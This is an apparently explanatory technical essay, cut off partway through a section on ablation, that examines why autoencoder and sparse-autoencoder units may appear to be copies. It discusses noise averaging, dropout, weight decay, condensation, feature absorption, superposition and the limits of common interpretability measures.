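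For their main experiment, Doi and Lewicki used patches of 8 by 8 pixels from 62 natural images. Subtracting each patch's average brightness left 63 dimensions. With 63 units, the error was 6.5, 10.1, 15.7 and 23.8 per cent of the data's variance at noise levels of 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. A code from independent component analysis (ICA), a close relative of sparse coding that assumes no noise, had an error of 82.7 per cent at the 80 per cent noise level. Doi and Lewicki then kept the noise at 80 per cent and tested up to 504 units, eight for each dimension.

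Doi and Lewicki stress that the best code with extra units does not duplicate the smaller code. Its units respond to a wider range of spatial frequencies, so some detect coarser patterns and others finer ones. But we can also work out from their results how well plain duplicates would have done. At 80 per cent noise, eight copies of a unit average out to one unit with 10 per cent noise, so eight copies of the code learned at 10 per cent noise would have that code's error, 6.5 per cent. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table.

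| Units per dimension | Error of the learned code | Error of plain copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 6.2% | 6.5% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from averaging more units. Making the units different from one another adds less than half a percentage point. So this kind of noise is a good reason for redundancy, but only a weak reason for the copies to be inexact.

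Doi, Balcan and Lewicki (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Robust Coding over Noisy Overcomplete Channels*, worked out when exact copies are the best choice. They dropped the sparseness term and kept the encoder and decoder linear. If the data have one dimension and variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible error with $M$ units is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\gamma^2 + 1}$$

where $\gamma^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of each unit. All the units are then copies, apart from their signs, since there is only one thing to represent.

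With two dimensions, the answer depends on how unequal they are. Let the data have variance $\lambda_1$ along the main direction and a smaller variance $\lambda_2$ along the other. Exact copies along the main direction are best only if

$$\gamma^2 \le \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_2} - 1}{M}$$

Doi and colleagues use variances of 1.87 and 0.13 as an example, for which the threshold is 1.40 with two units, 0.93 with three and 0.35 with eight. So at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, two units should be copies of each other, but three should not all point the same way. When the two variances are equal, codes with and without copies can perform equally well. For example, four units can form two pairs, with the units in each pair at right angles. The second pair can copy the first or be rotated relative to it.

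All the units should therefore copy one another when there are few of them, they are unreliable, and one direction dominates the data. A wide latent layer is the opposite case, because each added unit lowers the threshold. In a test on image blocks, with each unit limited to one bit, this kind of code had an error of 3.8 per cent with 64 units and 0.6 per cent with 512. ICA and wavelet codes with the same precision had errors above 30 per cent.

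### What noise does an autoencoder have?

An ordinary autoencoder is deterministic after training. The same image always produces the same activations, so $s$ is zero and a second copy has no noise to average out. Protection against noise can therefore explain the copies only if the network trained with dropout or added noise. The copies could then remain after the noise is gone, so the training settings matter as well as the finished network.

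Many autoencoders are trained to reconstruct clean images from versions with random noise added. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, studied this case with a single latent layer of ReLU neurons. In their main experiment, the layer had 10,000 neurons, and each input was a 256-number summary of a small CIFAR-10 photograph, computed by another network. Although the loss contained no sparsity penalty, fewer neurons were active for each input when the noise was stronger. When they trained on raw pixels instead, many neurons came to detect edges or small spots, much like neurons early in the visual system.

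They attribute this to three effects of the noise. Each neuron should stay off for most inputs, because a neuron that is firmly off passes on no noise. When it fires, it should be well above its threshold so that noise can't switch it off. Neurons should also have different encoder weights, because two neurons with similar weights receive similar noise from the same image.

Copies are the extreme case of that last effect. Their encoder weights are identical up to scale, so image noise disturbs them all in the same way, and the correlation $\rho$ is 1. Four copies that split one neuron's contribution to the output pass on exactly as much noise as that neuron would. Input noise therefore does not favour copies, and it pushes the network towards the specialised neurons that sparse coding also predicts. Bricken and colleagues did not count copies, but they report that activations in their noise-trained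 networks had low covariance.

The sparsity also remained after they gradually reduced the noise to zero. In small GPT-2 language models, they added noise just before each block's feedforward layer and later removed it. At one of the higher noise levels, 6, 2 and 13 per cent of the neurons in the three layers were active, compared with 17, 18 and 30 per cent in models trained without noise.

Independent noise has to enter at the latent neurons themselves. One could add Gaussian noise to each activation, but training can then raise the activations until the noise hardly matters. Similarly, when Bricken and colleagues injected noise only in the deeper layers of a network, the weights before that point became very large, which made the noise small by comparison.

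A variational autoencoder, which draws each latent value at random from a distribution that the encoder computes, also has independent noise. Its loss limits the signal by penalizing the information in each latent, but this penalty rises more slowly than the signal-to-noise ratio. In the simplest linear case, the penalty is 0.80 for one latent with a ratio of 4, and 1.39 in total for four copies with a ratio of 1 each, which are no more accurate. A single latent therefore gives a lower loss in this case, even though the noise is independent and the signal is limited.

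The best case for copies as protection against noise is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. A neuron can't make up for being switched off by firing more strongly. Suppose dropout silences each neuron half the time, and the decoder must reconstruct a feature of strength 1. With $n$ copies that contribute equally, the lowest expected squared error is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one neuron and 0.2 for four. Even if the four copies have no more total activity than the single neuron, their error is only 0.31. An L1 penalty would not cancel that advantage, because when the atoms have unit length, the penalty depends on the total activity and not on how the copies share it.

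However, dropout doesn't necessarily produce exact copies. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) analyses linear autoencoders whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. At the best solution under dropout, the weight vectors of all hidden neurons have equal length, so no single neuron matters much more than the rest. But neurons with equally long weight vectors can still differ. If one neuron carries a feature at strength 2 and another carries a second feature at strength 1, the network can equalize the lengths by rotating the pair, which gives a joint code where each neuron carries a mixture of both features. A ReLU layer can't rotate its neurons as freely, so copies are more plausible there.

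*Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) added noise at every layer of an autoencoder and found that dropout in both the autoencoder and later supervised training let larger networks waste less capacity. That result doesn't rule out copies, but it is not what one would expect if dropout mostly filled the extra neurons with duplicates.

### Redundant groups in wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) offer evidence that seems to support noise averaging directly. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, they studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers and concluded that a wide enough layer splits into groups of neurons, which they call clones, that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise.

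They picked neurons at random from the last hidden layer, set all the others to zero, and measured the classification error without retraining. They repeated this 500 times for each group size. They tested a fully connected network that judged whether MNIST digits were odd or even, with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 512 and 1,024 neurons in theirs. Above a certain group size, the gap between the error and its limit shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, as one would expect from averaging independent measurements.

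That critical size was about 50 neurons for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. A group that large still classified almost every training image correctly. A linear formula could also predict the whole layer's activations from the group almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. By this measure, the layer contained about ten clones for MNIST and about five each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

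A clone is therefore a random set of 50 to 200 neurons, none of which needs a duplicate in the layer. Suppose each of 512 neurons computed a different random mixture of the same 50 signals. Almost any 50 neurons would be enough to predict the rest, but two picked at random would typically have a correlation of only about 0.14, so inspecting neurons one at a time wouldn't reveal any copies. The experiment shows that the layer as a whole is redundant, which is different from finding three neurons that all detect the top bar.

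The noise in this account is the part of each activation that the linear formula fails to predict. It is the same every time the network sees a given image, and it reflects accidents of training rather than disturbances while the network runs. Averaging over these accidents can lower the error on new images, as Doimo and colleagues argue, but the benefit appears only on those images, so a loss computed on training images doesn't directly reward it.

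The pattern also depended on conditions that have little to do with noise. It appeared only when the networks trained with weight decay and reached zero error on the training set. Without weight decay, the errors of the linear prediction stayed strongly correlated. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the widest network had 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer but still misclassified about 8 per cent of the training images. That network had no clones, and even a random half of the layer could not account for the rest. Widening only the last layer of an otherwise too narrow network did not produce clones either. The role of weight decay suggests that the training procedure can create redundancy, whether or not the redundancy is useful.

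### Splitting a neuron for free

A ReLU neuron can turn into several copies without any change in the network's output or in its weight decay penalty. Take a neuron with input weights $w$, constant $b$ and output weights $v$, and replace it with $n$ copies, dividing all of these by $\sqrt{n}$. Halving the input to a ReLU halves its output, and the same holds for any other positive factor. Each copy therefore contributes $1/n$ of what the original did, and together they restore it:

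$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\sqrt{n}}\right) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

The squared weight penalty doesn't change either:

$$n\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{n} + \frac{\|v\|^2}{n}\right) = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$$

The split can be uneven. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) shows that it works for any non-negative factors whose squares add up to 1. Without weight decay, the split is even less constrained. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a narrow network at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Giving several neurons the same input weights and dividing the output weight among them in different proportions produces different stationary points in a wider network. If training reaches one of these points, the gradient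 won't move the weights away from it.

The tie depends on weight decay acting on both the encoder and the decoder. Some autoencoders fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Four copies can then each fire at a quarter of the original neuron's strength, with encoder weights a quarter as large. The sum of their squared encoder weights is a quarter of the original, so weight decay on the encoder alone favours copies.

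### An activity penalty breaks the tie

With weight decay on both incoming and outgoing weights, an added L1 penalty on activity is higher for a set of copies than for the single neuron they replace. When a neuron splits evenly into $n$ copies, each fires at $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original strength, so their activations add up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the original, or twice the original for four copies.

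The network can reduce this cost by shrinking its encoder weights and enlarging its decoder weights, but not enough to make up the difference. Suppose the input has strength 1, the reconstruction must be exact, and both penalties have weight 1. A single neuron with input weight $u$ needs an output weight of $1/u$, and it fires at $u$. For $n$ equal copies, with $u/\sqrt{n}$ as each one's input weight, the total cost is

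$$u^2 + \frac{1}{u^2} + \sqrt{n}\,u$$

For one neuron, this has a minimum of 2.94, at $u = 0.895$. The minimum rises to 3.31 for two copies and 3.80 for four.

In the previous section, the atoms had a fixed length, so the L1 penalty did not determine the choice between copies. Here splitting also shortens the decoder columns, so the neurons have to fire more in total to produce the same output. Whether an L1 penalty should remove copies therefore depends on how the autoencoder treats its decoder weights.

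An even split is also unstable under these two penalties. Two equal copies have 1.41 times the activity of a single neuron. If one copy contributes 70 per cent of the output and the other 30 per cent, the figure is 1.38, and it falls towards 1 as the split becomes more uneven. A small initial difference therefore tends to grow until one copy contributes all of the output. Only exactly equal copies would stay equal. Leftover copies are therefore much more likely in an autoencoder without an activity penalty, which is also where sparse coding explains the least.

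### Why training produces copies

The tie shows that copies can survive under weight decay, but not how they arise. Neurons start out different because their initial weights are random, so something must make them similar. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reviews one such process, condensation, in which neurons in the same layer tend to form groups with similar outputs during training.

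Training most clearly produces copies when the initial weights are very small. The network's output is then close to zero, so every neuron learns from nearly the same error, which is roughly the target itself. The neurons also share an update rule, which turns each neuron's input weights towards one of a few stable directions. If a layer has more neurons than stable directions, many neurons must share a direction. This alignment happens while the weights are still tiny, before the loss has fallen much.

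In one example from the overview, a network with 100 hidden neurons and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001 learned a function made of four ReLU pieces. The neurons first gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions grew during training. In another example, a convolutional network with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels was trained on MNIST. The filters showed no grouping at the start, but by the end many had nearly the same direction or exactly the opposite one, and the network classified 97.62 per cent of the test images correctly. In a ResNet-18, a larger image classifier trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer showed condensation, but the first showed far less.

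The number of groups grows because the few that form early in training can't fit the data well, so some neurons have to leave them and find new directions. Xu, Zhang and Zhou connect this with neuron splitting. A wide network whose neurons have all condensed into a few groups computes the same function as a narrow network, and it can reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, just as the narrow one would. The wide network has more ways to leave such a point, so training may eventually separate the copies. Copies should remain at the end of training mainly where the layer has more neurons than the task needs. In one case the overview cites, a network was learning to imitate a single neuron, and its neurons aligned early and never separated.

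For the bars network, this predicts that the first copies will be brightness detectors. Overall brightness varies more than anything else in these images, with a variance of 1.35, compared with 0.68 for any contrast between rows or between columns. Neurons that start from tiny weights should therefore first form a group that detects brightness, and detectors for individual bars would appear later, as neurons leave that group. Three copies of a top-bar detector could be three neurons that left together, but the most likely leftovers are neurons that still respond to overall brightness and so fire for every bar, including the top one.

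Researchers understand fairly well how small the initial weights must be for condensation in two-layer networks. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that in very wide ReLU networks with small initial weights, the input weights change a great deal relative to their starting size and the neurons condense, whereas with large initial weights they change too little for the neurons to align. If both layers start with a standard deviation of $m^{-\gamma}$, where $m$ is the width and this $\gamma$ is unrelated to the signal-to-noise ratio above, the boundary lies at $\gamma = 1/2$. The usual defaults in software such as PyTorch also have an exponent of 1/2, although they often apply it to the number of inputs instead of the width. For 100 units, that is a standard deviation of about 0.1, a thousand times larger than in the example above. An autoencoder with default settings may therefore condense only partly,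 or not at all. Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe condensation as a tendency that training settings can strengthen or suppress.

Dropout is one of those settings, and according to the overview, it causes condensation even when the initial weights have an ordinary size. The suggested reason is that the remaining neurons must compensate for the ones dropout removes, which works best if they have similar functions. On this account, the two explanations are the same for dropout, because training produces similar neurons as protection against the noise.

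### Weight decay can create copies late in training

Weight decay can also make neurons point in similar directions, even when the initial weights are large. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons from large initial weights, for which the usual theory predicts no condensation. The network learned a function of one variable from four training points. It reached its lowest training loss after 447 passes through the data, when its neurons still pointed in many directions. The weights then shrank until about pass 16,000. After that, the neurons began to align, and by pass 80,000 they had formed tight groups around a few directions.

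This is consistent with the tie, because weight decay gives the same penalty for one neuron as for several exact copies, but a higher penalty for neurons that are merely similar. The lowest penalty for a single neuron that does a job of strength 1 is 2, reached when its input and output weights each have length 1. If two neurons share the job and their input weights point 20 degrees to either side of the ideal direction, the penalty is at least 2.13, because of the triangle inequality from the previous section. Weight decay therefore pulls near-copies together until they are exact copies, and then no longer affects how many there are.

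For networks with a single output, *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) proves that at the best solution under weight decay, any neurons that fire on the same training examples and push the output in the same direction must be exact copies, up to scale. Sparse coding predicts the opposite, because its best dictionary would use the spare neurons for something else.

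The result is weaker for an autoencoder because it has many outputs. Two neurons can fire on the same images but respond to different parts of them, with each neuron's decoder weights rebuilding its own part. Weight decay then creates no pressure to merge them. Tight groups may also never form if training stops once the reconstruction loss levels off. In the experiment by Xu, Lin and colleagues, such groups formed only after training had run many times longer than it took to fit the data.

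## Could the neurons be carrying different features that only look alike?

The explanations so far assume that the neurons respond to the same feature, but the neurons may instead respond to different features that tend to appear in the same images. The redundancy would then be only apparent. Some versions of this idea are alternatives to sparse coding, while others follow from it.

### Correlated and nested features

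Two features can occur together so often that their neurons look like copies. Suppose the bars images were changed so that 90 per cent of those with the top bar also contained column 2, and vice versa, while each bar still appeared in one image in eight. A top-bar neuron and a column-2 neuron would then agree on 97.5 per cent of all images, and their firing would have a correlation of 0.89. But the two bars share only one pixel, so the cosine similarity of their atoms is 0.125. Removing either neuron would leave the network unable to represent that neuron's bar.

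Features can also be nested, meaning that one occurs only where the other does. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats this as set inclusion. Every image with a top bar contains a bar, so an "any bar" neuron and a "top bar" neuron both fire on all top-bar images. In a test using only those images, the two would look like copies. But the "any bar" neuron fires on 88 per cent of all images, and only 14 per cent of those contain the top bar.

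Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the units of an optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy. Two correlated features can each have their own unit if each one covers its full range of values while the other is off. The top bar and column 2 meet this condition because each sometimes appears without the other, however rarely. Nested features violate it, as in Dorrell's example, where "labrador" is never on while "dog" is off. No optimal dictionary therefore has one unit that fires for all dogs and another that fires only for labradors, unless their atoms are identical.

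A plain autoencoder has no activity penalty, so it doesn't have this restriction. If its "any bar" and "top bar" neurons both fire on top-bar images, that is evidence against L1 sparse coding as the explanation, at least where training came close to the best code.

### Absorption and splitting

An L1 penalty favors representing nested features with units that don't fire together. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a labrador is the sum of the two. With one atom for each direction, representing a labrador takes a total activity of 2. Rotating the labrador atom to point along the sum lets it represent a labrador by itself, with an activity of 1.41, while the dog unit stays inactive. Other dogs still require an activity of 1, so the penalty is lower with the same number of units.

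This is feature absorption, in which a specific unit takes over cases from a general one and leaves it with a gap that looks arbitrary, like a dog detector that does not fire on labradors. Absorption depends on the features being nested. If the labrador direction ever occurred without the dog direction, the two new atoms could not represent it with non-negative coefficients.

*Broken Latents* (2024) describes an SAE that did this in experiments on toy models. The data had four perpendicular features, including a specific feature that appeared only alongside a more general one, and the SAE had four latents. The latent for the general feature fired only when the specific feature was absent, and the latent for the specific feature added both features to the output.

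In language models nobody knows the true features, so researchers look for absorption indirectly. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a test based on the first letter of a word. Researchers train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the letter from the network's activations, and they identify the SAE's main latents for that letter. They then collect the words for which the probe is right but those latents are inactive. If another latent is active on such a word and points along the probe's direction, it has absorbed the first-letter feature for that word.

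Feature splitting is a related effect, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. With 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. In the simplest case, the narrow latents together cover what the broad one covered and hardly overlap. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that the splits did not form a clean tree, because latents could also merge as the dictionary grew.

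Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow units stands for "none of the other cases". In both absorption and splitting, units that would have overlapped become mutually exclusive, so they form a divided feature.

The exclusivity holds only for data like the dictionary's training data, so two units that divide a feature on one dataset can overlap on another. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on a layer of GPT-2 small and found no violations between any pair of about 3,700 latents on text like its training text. There were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly between nested latents. For instance, one latent responded to French loan words in English text, but on French pages it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

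A heavier penalty can also reverse the process and merge specific features into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although the general unit is now the one that takes over. They consider $k$ members of a family, such as kinds of fruit, that are active together, with an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active unit. A single family unit saves $k-1$ penalties. It also leaves out what is peculiar to each member, and if that part has size $\alpha$, the squared error is $k\alpha^2$. The two balance at

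$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three members and $\alpha = 0.5$, the single unit has a lower loss once the penalty exceeds 0.375. The formula predicted the penalty at which the change occurred to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested on synthetic data. The number of look-alike units in a sparse layer therefore depends on the penalty weight as well as on the data.

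### Does the penalty create the combinations?

The separate base64 latents could reflect a distinction that the language model itself makes between kinds of base64, or one that the SAE introduced. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues conjectured that the model contains a very large set of fine-grained features in tight clusters, which a small dictionary summarizes. As evidence, they note that the narrower latents affect the model's predictions differently. A latent for "the" in machine learning text promotes words such as "dataset", while one for "the" in abstract algebra promotes "quotient".

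In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) suggested instead that the model may have one feature for the word "the" and another for the topic, and that the SAE may merge them because the L1 penalty is lower when a single unit represents a common combination. The evidence from predictions fits both accounts, because a merged unit would also promote the words that go with its topic.

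Till's example has three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. The SAE could give each feature a latent, or it could use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, and ignore feature 3. Suppose the features are perpendicular with strength 1, and the loss is the one used earlier, half the squared error plus an L1 penalty of weight 0.1. A latent for the pair lowers the loss by 0.054 each time the pair appears, and a latent for feature 3 lowers it by 0.405 each time that feature appears. The second option is therefore better if the pair is at least 7.6 times as common as feature 3. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the pair needs to be only 1.9 times as common, which supports Till's point that a heavier penalty makes the problem worse.

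In the bars network, any given pair appears one-eighth as often as a single bar. Replacing a single-bar neuron with a pair neuron therefore wouldn't help a layer of sixteen neurons, and representing pairs becomes useful only when the layer has spare neurons. In other datasets, combinations may not be so much rarer than their parts. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" unit that replaces separate units for "red" and "triangle", with the same reconstruction error and fewer active units.

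One reader asked Till whether an encoder could produce such a code, since an input of feature 1 alone also partly matches the unit for the pair. Another reader supplied weights that work. The pair unit adds the two features and subtracts a threshold of 1, so it reaches 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. The unit for feature 1 alone subtracts feature 2 from feature 1. Like the earlier example of three atoms, this works only if the features have a fixed strength.

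Another reply argued that, with unlimited latents and data, an SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent, but would discard all the structure in the data. The commenter concluded that sparsity and reconstruction are not what researchers ultimately want, but that they give reasonable results at practical sizes, where too much splitting does less harm than too little. Till doubted that one encoder could keep so many similar latents from firing together, again because of varying strength.

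Experiments partly support the argument. One commenter trained a toy SAE on perpendicular features and found that it learned only combinations of them. *Broken Latents* tested four independent features, each present in a fifth of the inputs, with an SAE of eight latents. The SAE learned all four features, and one of the extra latents fired only when features 0 and 1 appeared together, as Till's argument predicts. Another was a duplicate, and the last two died. The best L1 code would have used all four extra latents for combinations, so training fell well short of it. The duplicate also suggests that an L1 penalty can leave a true copy in place, although this was a single small example.

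Till proposed a further penalty on atoms that point in similar directions. In a quick test on a one-layer language model, a commenter found that this lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about as many active latents. The atoms can therefore spread out with little loss in reconstruction, but the test didn't show that each had become a single feature. *Broken Latents* gives a reason to doubt that they had. When the encoder and decoder had to share weights, an SAE with enough latents learned every feature cleanly, even nested ones. With five latents for twenty features, nesting led it to learn mixtures that were already perpendicular to one another.

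*C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to the usual penalty, which applies to each input separately and so doesn't reward a unit for responding consistently across inputs. Adding a term that encourages this consistency reduced both effects in its experiments. Together with Dorrell's result, this makes the penalty a sufficient cause. A network may also have fine-grained features of its own, and only this second explanation can apply to a plain autoencoder.

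### Superposition comes from too few neurons

Neurons can also share a response because each of them serves several features. The main evidence on when this happens comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. One experiment used twenty features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when features were usually present, but as they became rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

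In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one dimension, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, and a ReLU for each output removes the wrong sign. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one input in eight, both appear in one input in 64. If each appears in one in 100, both appear in only one in 10,000, so collisions add little error when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the ReLU is essential, because the error with a ReLU falls towards zero as the features become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

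That hidden layer had no neurons in the usual sense, because rotating it changed nothing. Elhage and colleagues also tried a ReLU hidden layer, with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, many neurons served a single feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to serve several features, and a feature typically corresponded to a set of neurons. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, so an ordinary run may look less orderly.

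Superposition arises when a layer has too few neurons for its features, whereas copying uses neurons the layer could spare, although both can make sets of neurons look redundant. If eight neurons had to represent the sixteen bars, with three neurons for each bar, each neuron would help represent six bars instead of the average of 1.5 in the 32-neuron layer, and removing one would damage all six. Widening a layer should therefore reduce this sharing and leave more room for copies.

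A neuron that serves several features does not prove that the layer is short of neurons, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Random initial weights sometimes place several features on the same neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise can keep them there. Rotating a set of perpendicular features out of line with the neurons also makes single neurons respond to several features. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report from their earlier work that weighted combinations of neurons captured coherent features better, on average, than single neurons did. One would expect this result under superposition, but also after a rotation.

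Features in superposition resemble each other more when they are correlated. Elhage and colleagues found that a network keeps correlated features perpendicular if it has room. With less room it places them side by side, and with less still it merges them and stores only their sum. When they put three correlated pairs into two dimensions, rare features formed a hexagon with partners next to each other, and more common ones collapsed into one direction per pair. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that related words formed clusters in networks that stored which words appear in passages of internet text, especially in those trained with weight decay. Nearby directions produce similar responses across a layer's neurons, so two features in a cluster can be hard to tell apart without many inputs that contain only one of them.

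### Features that vary continuously

Some features vary continuously. A stroke can lean at any angle, and a layer may cover the range with several neurons that each have a different preferred angle. For example, nine neurons might have preferred angles 20 degrees apart, with each neuron firing for strokes within 20 degrees of its own. Nearly every stroke would then activate two neurons. Neighbours would share half of their range, and both would get the label "slanted stroke".

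The second neuron is still useful. One neuron's activity falls both when the stroke is fainter and when it leans away from the preferred angle. The ratio of two neighbouring neurons' activities distinguishes these cases. Whether the nine neurons carry one feature or nine therefore depends mostly on how we define a feature.

Sparse coding predicts this arrangement only when the variation changes the direction of the input vector. Dorrell proves that data along a single line, such as a pattern that only gets stronger or weaker, never needs more than two units, however much it varies. If the value is at its minimum in more than half of the data, one unit is enough. Otherwise the best code can use two units with opposite atoms, one for values above the middle and one for values below. A feature that changes direction, as a stroke does, has no such limit, so the best code keeps dividing its range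 among more units as the dictionary grows.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a language model that represents character count along a curve, which an SAE can approximate with several latents that each cover a short stretch. If a researcher finds many similar latents like these, the curve is part of the model's representation, but the number of latents depends on the width of the SAE.

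### Labels, top examples and selectivity scores

Even neurons with clearly different responses can receive the same label. Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the label can only be as precise as the categories they have in mind. In digit images, one neuron may respond to the top stroke of a 7 and another to its diagonal, but a researcher who sorts images by digit will label both "7 neurons". A digit class is a collection of features that usually occur together, and a network can't reconstruct a 7 from the class alone.

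The three base64 latents respond to different kinds of string, though anyone who labelled them all "base64" would have counted them as copies. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that one responded most to letters and another to digits. The third followed no obvious rule until they decoded the strings it responded to. Its strongest examples all decoded to strings with stretches of readable text, while those of the other two had none.

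Here is how two neurons can pass the usual checks and still differ on about half of the images that matter. Neurons P and Q both detect the top bar, but a column in the left half of the image switches P off and a column in the right half switches Q off. Their activations are

$$P = \max(0,\; T - L - 0.1R), \qquad Q = \max(0,\; T - R - 0.1L)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the top bar is present and 0 otherwise, and $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of columns in the left and right halves. Among images with the top bar, the cases are:

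| Columns present | Share of top-bar images | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | fires | fires |
| Right half only | 24% | fires | silent |
| Left half only | 24% | silent | fires |
| Both halves | 17% | silent | silent |

The neurons disagree on 49 per cent of top-bar images, but their top examples come from the same set of images. Each neuron's maximum activation is 1, which it reaches only when the top bar appears with no columns. Shared top examples are therefore not enough to show that two neurons are copies, although copies always share them because a scale factor doesn't change which images rank highest.

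A selectivity score also fails to distinguish P from Q. One common version takes a neuron's mean activation on images with the feature, subtracts its mean activation on images without it, and divides by the sum of the two means. P and Q never fire without the top bar, so both get the maximum score of 1. The score penalizes a neuron for firing when the feature is absent but not for failing to fire when it is present. P would still score 1 if it fired for only one top-bar image in a thousand.

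Agreement over the whole dataset is misleading too. P and Q are both on or both off in 94 per cent of all images, mainly because both are off when there is no top bar. The correlation between whether P fires and whether Q fires is 0.55 over all images, but exactly zero within the top-bar images, because the columns in the left half are independent of those in the right.

Automated labelling does not remove these problems. Usually, a language model describes a latent from its examples, and researchers then test how well the description predicts when the latent fires. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that trained SAEs scored 0.90 on this kind of test, while SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values scored 0.87. A description can evidently predict a latent's activity well even when training has barely shaped the latent's direction, so two latents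 with equally good descriptions of "top bar" may still be as different as P and Q.

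## Which measurements would tell the explanations apart?

Neurons P and Q passed the usual checks but responded differently to half of the top-bar images. A better set of tests compares the activity of A, B and C image by image, removes the neurons separately and together, and retrains the network under different conditions. The comparisons and removals show how the network divides the work among the three neurons, but only retraining can show what caused that division.

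### Correlation on images that contain the bar

Copies have a correlation of 1, even when one fires twice as strongly as another, because correlation ignores scale. Now suppose that A, B and C each handle a third of the top-bar images, never fire together, and always fire at strength 1. On images with the top bar, each neuron has a mean activity of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9. The product of any two activities is always zero, so the correlation is

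$$r = \frac{0 - \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}}{\frac{2}{9}} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

Over all images, this relationship almost disappears. If the bar appears in a tenth of them, each neuron fires on one image in 30, and the same calculation gives a correlation of −1/29, or about −0.03. With the probability of 1/8 used so far, it gives about −0.04. The neurons seem unrelated because all three are inactive on most images, so the correlation has to be computed only on images that contain the feature.

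Selecting those images by which neurons fire can create a false trade-off. Suppose a researcher keeps only the images on which at least one of two neurons fires. If the neurons detect unrelated bars, each present in one image in eight, their correlation is then −0.875, entirely because the selection has removed the images on which neither fires. The researcher should instead select images by what they contain, which is one reason to use data with known features.

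The bars should also vary in brightness. If every top bar is equally bright, each copy gives the same response to every top-bar image, so the correlation between copies is undefined. With brightness spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, copies correlate at 1, while neurons that divide the feature correlate at −0.44. If the network trained with noise in its latent layer, the noise should be off during the measurement, because independent noise makes copies look less alike.

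A joint code can resemble copies on these images because its three neurons all become more active as the bar gets brighter. The two differ on images without the top bar, where copies are inactive but, in a joint code, A still fires for row 2 and B for column 5, independently of each other. If A and B are simply on or off, their correlation over all images is 0.47.

Comparing decoder weights is easier, since it needs no images. But Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* that the cosine similarity between decoder columns does not reflect how the neurons behave on data. Three neurons that divide the images containing the top bar among themselves may all have the same decoder column, since each has to reconstruct the same bar. The cosine similarity between any two is then 1, although they never fire on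 the same image.

### Removing one neuron, then all three

Correlation doesn't show whether the network relies on a neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* grades claims about features on a scale where a successful probe supports only a weak claim and the strongest claims require an intervention. The simplest intervention is ablation.

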